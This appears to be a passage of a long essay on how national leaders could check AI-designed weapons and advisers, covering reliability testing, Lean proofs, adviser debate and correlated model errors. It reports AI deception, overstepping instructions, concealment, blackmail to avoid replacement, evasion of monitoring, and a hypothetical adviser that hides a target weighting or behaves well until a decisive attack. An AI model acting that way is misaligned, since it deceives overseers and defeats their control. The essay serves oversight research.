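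More than one of these explanations could be true. A force that strikes a target every 86 seconds on average leaves people less time to notice an old photograph or follow up a warning. But the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, since many teams work at once and planners may have selected some targets months earlier. To tell the explanations apart, investigators would need to know what the approving officer saw, how long they had, and how often officers rejected Maven's recommendations.

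So far, the Minab case shows that having commanders in the chain of decision did not prevent a terrible mistake. It doesn't show that AI caused the mistake or that officers approved targets without thinking. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That conclusion is reasonable even if an old map turns out to have caused the mistake at Minab.

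Speed can also weaken a leader's control even when every target is lawful. Shereshevsky gives the example of a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI that finds 50 in a day. Armed forces used to leave many lawful targets alone partly because they couldn't find or attack them all. A head of government who approves attacks on military sites might therefore get a far more destructive campaign than the same order would once have. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, and isn't sure that forces without AI would be much more restrained.

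### From operators to heads of government

None of these experiments involved a head of government. Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public as subjects partly on the grounds that fairly junior personnel, not senior White House officials, identify aircraft. That defence is sensible, but it also means the results are weak evidence about presidents. The direct evidence about leaders is mostly their own remarks and a few press reports, which don't show how often they check an AI's advice or change their minds because of it.

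Unlike operators, heads of government can order a second opinion and may have weeks to consider a design, so they have less reason to rush. But they are beginners in most of the fields they make decisions about. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the people who did worst during practice were the most likely to change their answers after the AI's advice. A leader reading about interceptor software is probably more like them than like the cadets.

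Participants in the two aircraft experiments were also asked to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's. A leader who receives a finished program usually hasn't formed an answer to compare it with. Officials could easily copy this step by asking the leader, before any design arrives, how much the capital matters relative to the border town. Anyone who checked could then see whether the value of *V* differed from the leader's answer.

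The evidence of algorithm aversion is less reassuring for AI designs. Israeli soldiers were more cautious when they knew that intelligence came from an AI and could see that civilians might die. But a leader may get the interceptor program from a ministry, in an ordinary two-page summary that mentions neither the AI nor the town. The commanders who nearly intercepted the Chinese ship also weren't told that AI had contributed to the report.

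Having weeks to decide helps only if someone can use the time to check the design. When Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias, they excluded the rounds in which part of the aircraft was completely hidden, because participants could not verify the advice. A leader is in much the same position if no official can understand the design.

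## Can anyone establish that an AI-designed tool does what the leader was told?

Officials who can't follow the interceptor program's design can still test the finished program against simulated attacks, demand a proof that it obeys certain rules, or read the parts they have time for. How far they get depends on the claim they are checking, because showing that the program stops nine missiles in ten takes different evidence from showing that it never fires at an airliner.

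### What 30,000 clean trials show

Suppose the two-page summary lists the program's failure rate as below one attack in 10,000. To support that claim with the 95 percent confidence testers usually want, officials need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, testers can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a cutoff of about 3/*n*, which is one in 10,000 when *n* is 30,000.

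A single failure raises the number to about 47,000. If the advisory AI then repairs the fault, strictly speaking it is a new program, and the officials have to start counting again. The same goes for every improved version the AI delivers overnight.

If each simulated attack takes a minute, 100 computers would finish 30,000 of them in five hours. The same number of live firings, at two a day, would take 41 years, so almost all the evidence has to come from simulations.

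Some tools need a far lower failure rate. Aircraft control systems, for example, should have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated that testing one copy of such a system until it first failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

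Fixing faults as they are found doesn't solve this, because the remaining faults are the rare ones. In one data set that Butler and Finelli used, a program still failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers removed one bug. The failure rate fell to 11 percent after the second repair and 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

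They allow an exception for systems that seldom receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system acts only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. An air defence that may fight only a few battles is arguably closer to this case than to an aircraft's controls, at least if officials count each attack as one trial.

Other specialists also place the limit between these extremes. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He also argues that those who merely follow a standard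 may miss chances to reduce risk. A rate of one in 10,000 is modest enough to be achievable.

Having three versions of the program vote on each decision may help less than officials hope, because the versions' failures are often not independent. If each version failed in one attack in 10,000, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together in only about three attacks in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. If one AI wrote all three interceptor programs, they could easily share a flaw in how they handle decoys.

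### The enemy chooses the attack

The 3/*n* rule applies to real attacks only if they resemble the simulated ones. Suppose the program fails against any salvo of more than 200 missiles, and the simulator produces such a salvo once in 100,000 attacks. The chance that 30,000 trials will include none is 74 percent. If none does, the officials will report, correctly, that the failure rate under their test conditions is below one in 10,000, but the program will still fail if the neighbour launches 250 missiles.

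The neighbour also has good reason to look for such a weakness. Simpson points out in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that a military system's usefulness depends on how well it predicts an adversary, and that in a real war "the enemy has a vote". The enemy will change tactics after seeing the system at work, so a good record from the first week of a war may not last.

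Testers should deliberately include strange attacks, but they can't try every kind. If they describe an attack by 20 yes-or-no features, such as darkness, jamming, decoys and a launch from the sea, there are more than a million combinations, and 30,000 trials can cover fewer than 3 percent of them. Most faults depend on only a few features at once, so good testers will still find many. They are much less likely to find a fault that appears only with an exact and unusual combination. Theoretical work also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a designer can plant some flaws that no efficient testing will find.

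Butler and Finelli also mention the difficulty testers have in deciding whether each of the program's answers was right, which matters more here than it does for aircraft. Sending all three interceptors to defend the capital is correct when the capital's weight, *V*, is 40 and wrong when it is 10. A test record with no errors may therefore show only that the program met the standard of whoever chose *V*.

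### Proof instead of trials

Testing covers only some of the circumstances a program may face, while *formal verification* can cover all of them. It starts with a *specification*, a precise statement of what the tool must and must not do. Someone then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification, and a separate program, the checker, confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic.

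Suppose the leader wants both places defended whenever there are enough interceptors. The specification could require the program to assign at least one interceptor to each place when one missile is heading for each and at least two interceptors remain. It could also require that the program never assign more interceptors than it has.

A very simple program might assign one interceptor to the town whenever at least two remain, and the rest to the capital. If the stock *n* is at least 2, the town gets 1 and the capital gets *n* − 1, which is also at least 1, for a total of *n*. If *n* is 0 or 1, the capital gets any that remain, and the rule about defending both places doesn't apply. These two cases cover every possible stock, so nobody has to test the program on any particular number.

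If the program has *V* fixed at 40, an attempt to prove the same rule will fail, because with two or three interceptors the program leaves the town with none. The officials would learn this even if they hadn't thought to simulate that attack and didn't know about *V*.

A real interceptor program has far too many cases for anyone to check by hand, but the officials only have to trust the proof checker and agree with the specification. They don't have to understand the proof. They also don't have to hunt for hidden flaws, because no valid proof exists for a program that breaks the rule in even one circumstance, whether by accident or by design. This is a great advantage over testing when the designer is more capable than the people checking the work.

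### Accepting what nobody has read

Mathematicians demonstrated this in late 2026. On 23 November the AI company Anthropic published a proof by its Claude model of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. Roughly, the theorem is that as the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The question had been open since the 1970s.

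*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of a 70-page paper and roughly 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that Anthropic acknowledged no human mathematician had checked it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow still treated it as settled in a blog post the next day, *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), and called it the field's most important result of the year, at least for now. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explained that Lean had certified the proof to a standard well above what journals normally demand.

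The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge had released three days earlier, was 17 million lines long. Reading it at 1,000 lines an hour would take more than eight years of full-time work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library announced the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the intended one. Several checkers, some written by outside contributors in other programming languages,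 had accepted the proof. A defence ministry could copy almost every step of this procedure.

The procedure is reliable only if the checkers are. Lean relies on a program called the kernel to approve every proof, and the kernel is small enough for people to study closely. But *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), written by one of Lean's developers, describes a spike in 2026 of newly discovered bugs in the kernel and other checkers, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone told it to. The developers responded by collecting more independent checkers (there are now 36) and by writing checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness.

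Lean is now used mainly in mathematics, but according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), it began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that code is correct. Such proofs used to be very expensive. In 2009 an Australian team finished verifying seL4, an operating system core of fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. Few governments would pay for that much work to check a program they expected to replace in a year.

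AI has made proofs much faster to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had been working on such a proof since 2024 and expected to need years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* observes that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to reading them.

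One of the year's results is close to a verified tool. In October an OpenAI model designed a faster algorithm for a famous logic problem than most experts had thought possible, and supplied a Lean proof. A verified air-defence program would be much harder. It would have to choose the right interceptors, read real radars and finish in time, and somebody would have to write all those requirements into the specification.

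### Who wrote the specification?

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but there is no such agreement about "protect us from the missiles". If the advisory AI turns those words into a specification, writes the program and supplies the proof, the officials can be certain only that the program does what the AI wrote down. If that specification included a *V* of 40, the program would be provably correct but would not defend the town.

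People who write specifications also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. For example, a program that never fires satisfies the rule "never fire at an airliner". Every rule about what the program must not do therefore needs another rule about what it must do. People usually notice that a rule is missing only after they see a program that would break it.

Even with a good specification, people may misunderstand what the proof covers. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof about its algorithm establishes a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the accompanying paper does. This was harmless, because either bound refutes the hypothesis. But if the summary of a weapons program slightly overstated what had been proved, the leader would have no way of noticing. The Lean community avoided this problem with the Riemann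 hypothesis by putting the statement in a separate file and comparing it with what Alpöge's code proved.

Claims about the physical world are harder to prove. Sutherland confirmed that the Riemann proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A proof about the interceptor program would have to assume many other things, such as how accurately the radar measures speed and how often an interceptor hits. For example, the claim that two interceptors leave the capital with a 4 percent risk follows from an 80 percent hit rate if each interceptor's success is independent of the other's. If both came from a factory that installed faulty fuses in a fifth of its batches, they might fail together, and the risk would be 20 percent even though the proof contained no error.

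"Airliner" needs a definition too. It might mean any aircraft that broadcasts a civilian signal and follows a filed route. Officials can prove that the program never fires at such an aircraft, but the proof wouldn't cover a real airliner with a broken transmitter.

Proofs can still be useful to a leader, because a specification is usually much shorter than the program and officials can question it. For example, they can ask a verification tool to find an attack in which the specification allows the town to go undefended, and it would return the case with three interceptors. A leader could ask for this without having heard of *V*, but would have to think of asking about the town.

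Proofs can also rule out some of the other things a tool might do. Nobody can list every way the program might leak radar data, but officials can require that it send messages only to the launchers and the command centre. A proof that the program follows this rule excludes every other destination, including ones they haven't thought of. Restricting what a program can reach is often easier than describing everything it should do once it gets there. This kind of restriction doesn't help with the interceptors, because the program has to be able to launch them.

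### Designs that work but that nobody can explain

Inspection is the oldest of the three methods and the one that AI design threatens most. In 2024 the engineer Kaushik Sengupta and his colleagues at Princeton University published AI-generated designs for parts of wireless chips. The metal shapes look almost random, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them, though they can perform better than conventional ones. Engineers can still build the chips and measure the signals. The measurements are good evidence because radio waves, unlike an opponent, don't adapt to defeat a chip.

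In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an algorithm modelled on evolution to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit worked well, but its performance fell when Thompson disabled certain cells that had no wiring path to the output. It also fell when he moved the circuit to a different part of the chip. The circuit had come to depend on physical quirks of the chip that no engineer would have included in a design or specification.

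Being hard to explain is arguably part of a military plan's value. Simpson expects AI to produce war plans as surprising as AlphaGo's play against Lee Sedol, and thinks much of AI's advantage in war will come from this "unpredictable brilliance". In simulated air combat, an AI beat a human pilot five to nil, partly by flying straight at its opponent and firing in the moment before they passed. Human pilots aren't allowed to do this in training because the risk of a collision is so high. Simpson adds that how well the simulation predicts a real fight is a separate question.

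On this view, a leader who approves only plans that the staff can explain will miss the most valuable ones. This is a serious disadvantage, and a less careful enemy may approve plans its staff can't explain. But bad plans look wrong too, and a commander who can't tell them from good ones can judge them only by the system's general reliability.

An AI's overall reliability may be a poor guide to its reliability when it surprises people. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are much what the staff would have suggested, all of them good. Of the 50 surprising ones, 30 are brilliant and 20 are disastrous. The AI is right 98 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent of the time when it surprises people. A commander who relied on the 98 percent figure would trust it far too much when the staff objected. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping a separate record of recommendations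 that experts disagreed with, though they may have to wait a long time for enough of them.

People may also come to understand a design that no one can explain at first. Fan Hui, a professional Go player who was judging the match, at first thought AlphaGo's famous move was bad, but he later explained how it had connected all the stones already on the board. Sometimes an AI design is hard to follow only because nobody has yet asked for a clearer one. Two researchers posted simpler versions of OpenAI's algorithm within days of its appearance in October, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

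But catching up takes time. The day after Anthropic published its proof of VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson accepted the result but admitted he understood little of the method so far. Mathematicians can wait a while to understand a proof, because the theorem stays true while they study it. A head of government with a surprising war plan may have only days, and the enemy may have moved by the time the staff understand the plan.

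### Should AI write the rules or make the decisions?

Some tools are much easier to inspect than others, so a government could try to allow only the easier kind. *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (Rivelli, 2025) proposes something similar for critical systems in general. Large language models produce their answers partly by chance and sometimes make things up, so Rivelli doesn't want them to control these systems directly. He writes that "we need AGIs [artificial general intelligences] to produce solutions, not actions". The models would design fixed algorithms, which ordinary computers would run only if elected bodies, or even voters in a referendum, approved them.

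Under Rivelli's conditions, the AI must write its code in self-contained modules that engineers can test separately, with comments that explain the technical details and the reasons for each choice. Engineers should formally verify the most critical parts, review the rest over several rounds, and monitor the program while it runs.

The proposal has advantages. Given the same inputs, a fixed program will do what it did in the trials. It can't persuade an official to do anything. Officials can store an approved version, compare it with the one in use, and take as long as they like to study it. If a language model assigned the interceptors directly, officials would have none of these assurances, and a slight change in wording might change its decision.

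But the interceptor program in the missile-defence example is already a fixed algorithm that an AI designed and a human approved, and it still has a *V* of 40 that the leader doesn't know about. The human decision Rivelli describes comes after the design, when the leader can usually only accept the design, refuse it or send it back. Comments in the code might reveal *V*, but the AI would write those too, and computers don't check whether comments are true. Rivelli suggests that experts struggling with the code could ask the AI to explain it. That would help if the AI is honest and competent, but the experts are examining the code partly to find out whether it is.

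It's also unclear that fixed rules make a program easy to check. A trained neural network can be fixed, always giving the same output for the same input, and still be impossible to follow. Some very simple rules behave in ways that nobody can predict without running them, as Rivelli acknowledges. A program is easier to check when people can state what it should do and verify it piece by piece.

Rivelli also accepts that fully verifying very complex code may be impossible in the near term, that even a modular program may become too intricate for people to understand, and that no framework can guarantee safety against an advanced AI that sets out to deceive. He expects some problems to be too messy for fixed rules. For these, he suggests a fixed core that uses machine learning for certain tasks, such as interpreting inputs.

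A missile defence would probably need this kind of mixture. Fixed rules can assign interceptors, but telling a warhead from a decoy on a noisy radar screen takes machine learning. Engineers could prove that the program never fires at anything it has labelled an airliner, but they could only test whether it labels every airliner correctly. The leader would have to know whether an assurance in the summary rested on proof or on testing, because in two pages they could look much the same.

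Rivelli's proposal is therefore best seen as a way to move a tool into a category that people can check more easily, but it doesn't settle what they should check for. A leader would first need to ask Rivelli's closing questions about who controls the prompts and who makes the operating decisions.

### From exact problems to war plans

The table ranks several kinds of AI-designed tools from easiest to hardest to verify. The order is approximate, and a badly written specification can make any of them harder to verify.

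| Tool | Best evidence available | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm for an exactly stated problem | A computer-checked proof | It may be the wrong problem |
| A lock, or a limit on where a program can send data | A proof for the software and inspection of the hardware | People may share the codes, or the hardware may have a fault |
| A radio chip | Measurements across its whole working range | Conditions outside that range |
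| A program that assigns interceptors by fixed rules | Proofs of particular rules, together with simulations | Hidden weights and wrong assumptions about the interceptors |
| A radar classifier that separates missiles from decoys and airliners | Tests on realistic data | An enemy who builds new decoys |
| A surveillance system that flags suspects | Comparison with cases in which investigators learned the truth | Nobody may ever learn about the suspects it missed |
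| A war plan | War games, expert criticism and the adviser's past record | The enemy's response, and disagreement about what counts as success |

The tools near the top have an exact purpose and face nobody who is trying to defeat them. Further down, the purposes are vaguer and opponents matter more. The surveillance system is below the radar classifier because engineers can test the classifier by flying a real decoy past the radar, but no one can test the surveillance system on a realistic set of secret conspirators whose guilt is already known.

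Many real tools belong in several rows. The leader who approves the missile defence is approving fixed rules, a classifier and probably some AI-designed hardware. A proof about the rules gives no protection if the classifier labels a decoy as a missile and the program wastes its last interceptor on it.

War plans come last because only a war can fully test them. Officials can prove that the trucks have enough fuel to reach the border, and they can simulate the plan against a thousand different enemies, but they can't prove that the real enemy will give up. If the AI has recommended something no general would have thought of, they can't learn much from past wars either. In that case the leader has little choice but to judge the adviser rather than the plan.

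## Can the leader judge the adviser instead of the tool?

Patients who can't judge a diagnosis can sometimes judge the doctor. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how far this can go when novices must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, but lack the time, money or ability to become experts themselves. The problem goes back at least to Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether anyone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman disagreed, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones.

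Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials, their interests and their past record. A leader could use all five to judge an AI adviser, but most of them are weaker evidence about an AI than about a human.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

Experts argue largely with what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is a fair sign of who knows more. Speed and fluency are much weaker signs, since a well-coached witness can have both. A chatbot can answer any objection within seconds and in good prose, whether or not the answer is right, so a leader should ignore its fluency.

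It's more useful to ask what the AI was in a position to know. Goldman imagines someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed while a bystander describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the bystander is blindfolded. Suppose an advisory AI is confident that its interceptor program can handle the neighbour's decoys. If the AI never had any radar recordings of those decoys, its confidence gives officials very little reason to believe it. Officials can find out whether it had the recordings without understanding the program.

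Credentials show that established experts have examined someone and were satisfied. An AI's nearest equivalents are its test scores and the reports of outside evaluators. A leader can learn less from these than from a degree, because people's abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. An engineer who has passed difficult exams can nearly always follow a simple instruction too, but a model that scores highly in engineering may not be able to.

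As for interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI has no salary or shares, so a leader would have to ask what its developer gains if the government approves the design. This is one of the easier things to check, because any official can read a contract. But a contract won't reveal unintended leanings that a model picked up in training.

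### A good record on small tasks

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence for judging the expert. Novices can use it even if they couldn't have answered the questions themselves, because some answers become easy to check later. In 2000 hardly anyone could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

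A ministry can mark an advisory AI's routine work in the same way. If the AI forecasts how much fuel each base will need, officials will have thousands of marked answers within a year. For war plans and missile defences, the right answer may never become clear. A leader would expect a peaceful year if the defence had deterred a neighbour, but also if the neighbour had never meant to attack.

The thousands of marked forecasts may not help much. Suppose the leader is 90 percent sure that the AI is good at everything, but sees a 10 percent chance that it is good at routine work and would mishandle a large attack. The AI then makes 5,000 perfect fuel forecasts. Both kinds of adviser would have produced that record, so the leader should still be 90 percent sure, and would be no surer after another 5,000.

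Evidence from real attacks would be far more relevant, but very little exists. If the AI has designed three air defences and all three have survived an attack, the leader can rule out only failure rates above 63 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Even ten successes would rule out only rates above 26 percent.

An AI that ignores instructions about fuel will probably ignore them elsewhere, so a poor record on small tasks is a good reason to distrust it. A perfect record is less informative, partly because an AI that plans to betray the leader in a large attack has good reason to behave well until then. An AI with no such plan could also do well on small tasks and then fail in a large attack, because the attack involves things that never came up in the small tasks.

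A record also applies only to a particular version of a model. Goldman says novices can extend some of their trust in proven experts to the people those experts trained. The equivalent for an AI would be trusting the next version from the same developer, but events in September 2026 showed that this can be risky.

### Do current systems keep to their instructions?

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had released GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to follow it with the new version in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,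 and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers.

Gangwar adds that the new version had seemed likely to be much better at handling tasks without human help. A government happy with GPT-6 Astra would have had good reason to want the new version, and nothing in the older model's record would have warned of the problem. It is reassuring that OpenAI's tests caught the problem and that the company acted on them. But a leader who relies on such tests has to trust the developer to run them and to accept the consequences of a bad result.

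Some failures have come to light only after a system acted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that AI agents took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs of one cyber test, going beyond their assigned task. It was one of several such incidents across the industry. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened controls on the agents' internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

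Developers try to prevent such behaviour through *alignment training*, which is meant to make a model act as they intend. Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

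There has also been progress. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested mostly older Claude models on fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI that is about to lose its job can blackmail the engineer responsible. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. Surprisingly, this cut its misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

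Kutasov and colleagues got an even better result from examples that looked nothing like the test. In these examples, a person faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on them cut misbehaviour to about zero with roughly a 28th as much text as the most successful set of dilemmas similar to the test, and the model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. They conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can be more effective than only showing it the right actions.

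Their results also show that a test score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A ministry that looked only at the blackmail score would have seen little difference between the two. An adviser's name can also affect its behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, and a defence ministry could easily give its adviser a different name.

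AI systems can now do some of this repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced all ten and carried over to a test that the agents hadn't used. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did less well.

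These were all failures that someone had already learned to measure. It's hard to imagine a standard test for whether an AI will tell a head of government about *V*, the capital's weight in the interceptor program, when that leader would have wanted to choose it. Kutasov and colleagues also accept that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. A leader can't count on reading an AI's reasoning to see what it is trying to do, either, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening.

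### Setting advisers against each other

A leader who can't find a trustworthy adviser might do better with two whose biases are opposed. In 2001 the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended the standard model of biased advice to two experts who both know the right answer and speak in turn. If both lean the same way, the leader gains nothing by consulting the second. If they lean opposite ways, consulting both always helps, and when the experts can also rebut each other, the leader may learn the exact truth. In the interceptor purchase, an adviser who wants to buy 50 too few interceptors has a good motive to expose one who wants to buy 50 too many.

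The following year another economist, Marco Battaglini, showed that two biased experts can be even more useful when a decision has several parts. Suppose one adviser wants too many interceptors but doesn't care where they go. The other wants too many near the capital but doesn't care about the total. The leader should ask the first adviser only where to put the interceptors and the second only how many to buy. Neither then has a reason to lie, however strong their biases.

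Both results assume that the experts know the truth, don't collude, and have biases the leader knows, which is rarely the case with an AI. Two AIs trained on much the same text may well be biased in the same direction, and in Krishna and Morgan's model the second would then be useless.

AI researchers have tried to create the opposition artificially. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training two AIs to argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The training rewards the AI that the judge picks. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, making honesty the winning strategy. Goldman's advice to notice which expert leaves objections unanswered relies on a similar hope.

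In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories they hadn't read. Two AI debaters, who could read and quote the story, argued for different answers. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. Weaker AI judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. These results are encouraging for a leader who mainly lacks access to information, as presidents did with the nuclear war plan. But the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested judges who could see everything the debaters saw and were merely less capable, like a leader who has the interceptor program's full code. They found that debate had no consistent advantage over letting these judges answer alone.

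Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap in ability between an overseer and a stronger system grows. They treated oversight as a contest and gave each side an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. In their model, a player's rating in a particular contest rises with its general ability, but only within a certain range. Below that range the player performs very badly, and above it extra ability makes no difference.

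They checked this model on a version of the simple game Nim, then fitted it to debate, Mafia (a party game about identifying hidden opponents), finding a backdoor in computer code, and a war game. They also considered the best case for the overseers, in which trusted models check somewhat stronger ones, which then check stronger ones still. They calculated how often this chain would succeed against a system 400 points above the original overseer in general ability. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent, counting a draw as half a win.

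| Contest | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the system gets stronger. They come from curves fitted to models available by early 2025, so a leader can't use them to predict how any particular pair of today's models would do. But the rates differ widely between contests, and judging an AI-designed weapon program seems closer to finding a flaw in code than to debating a question. In the code contest, even a well-organised chain of overseers would usually fail.

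Debate may be more useful to a leader as a source of objections than as a way of picking a winner. Suppose a rival AI says that the program leaves the border town undefended when three interceptors remain. The leader can understand that claim, and officials can check it in a minute by simulating the attack. Nobody has to trust the rival or be impressed by its debating. The leader doesn't even have to know that *V* exists, as long as the rival does.

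A rival could also raise 200 objections, most of them trivial, and bury the one that matters. A more basic problem is that a rival that would also have set *V* at 40 may see nothing to object to.

### Advisers that share their mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of the flaws in a design. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1 percent. But if the same flaws tend to fool both of them, more will get through. If each misses a share *m* of the flaws, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

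*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. Adding the second reviewer then reduces missed flaws by 45 percent, compared with 90 percent if their errors were independent.

A second reviewer's approval should add less to the leader's confidence if the two reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose one design in five has a serious flaw and the reviewers never object to a sound one. After one reviewer approves a design, there is still a 2.4 percent chance that it is flawed. A second approval reduces this to about 0.25 percent if the reviewers' errors are independent, but only to about 1.4 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

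Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru is wrong, so are all the followers, and their agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's principle is that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. People do sometimes choose a guru for good reasons, and their choice is then some evidence in the guru's favour. That doesn't apply to ten copies of one model, so Goldman seems right about them.

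Models from different companies can be very similar, even though they aren't copies of one another. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had picked wrong answers at random, about eight models would typically have chosen the most common wrong answer to each of these questions. On one question all 37 gave the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Some of those questions may have had a mistake in the answer key, but such mistakes seem unlikely to explain the wider pattern.

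Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so 97 percent of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99.8 percent of the time, even though they have no publicly known connection. The questions that both of them got wrong made up about 22 percent of the test.

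More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. A government that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects, and could sometimes do better with a weaker pair. For example, if two reviewers each miss 5 percent of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.8, both will miss about 4.1 percent of flaws. If each misses 10 percent but the correlation is 0.3, both will miss 3.7 percent.

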